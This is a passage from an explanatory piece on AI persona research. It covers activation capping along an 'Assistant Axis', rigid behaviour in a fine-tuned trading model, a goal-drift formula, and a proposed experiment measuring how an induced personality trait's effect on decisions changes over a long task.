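In this formula, h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis (with length 1) and τ is the lowest allowed position on it. If τ is 5, the formula moves an activation at 2 up to 5 and leaves one at 7 unchanged. The best settings reduced harmful answers to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60% without lowering test scores. The same formula might maintain an induced trait if v were a trait vector, but capping along the Assistant Axis could weaken any persona that is unlike the assistant.

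Traits induced by fine-tuning should be the least affected by conversation length, but fine-tuning can make a model's behavior rigid. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,202 trading examples, the loss-averse version chose to hold almost every day, apparently because its training examples were one-sided.

### The missing measurement

Experiments that track an induced personality trait's effect on each decision over a long task are still rare. Menon and colleagues' trading simulation shows how to do it for goals. At every step, they calculate

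drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

Drift is 0.2 if an agent with a $100 budget puts $80 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones. Drift depends only on the agent's investments, so a change in tone can't affect it.

A personality trait has no correct choice, so the comparison has to be with the same model without the persona at the same step:

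effect at step t = average choice with the persona − average choice without it

Suppose agreeable agents give away $50 at step 1 and agents without a persona give away $30. At step 100, the amounts are $36 and $32. The persona's effect, which is the difference between the two groups, has fallen from $20 to $4, so a fifth remains. Someone who looked only at the agreeable agents would see a smaller drop, from $50 to $36.

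The experiment would also need to rate the tone of each message and, at regular intervals, give a copy of the agent the same decision with a new partner. If the agent gave less in the main task but its copies did not, the situation would be overriding the trait. If both gave less while the messages stayed warm, the trait would have stopped affecting the agent's decisions but not its tone. Removing the persona halfway through some runs would show how much of the remaining effect comes from the agent imitating its own earlier gifts.
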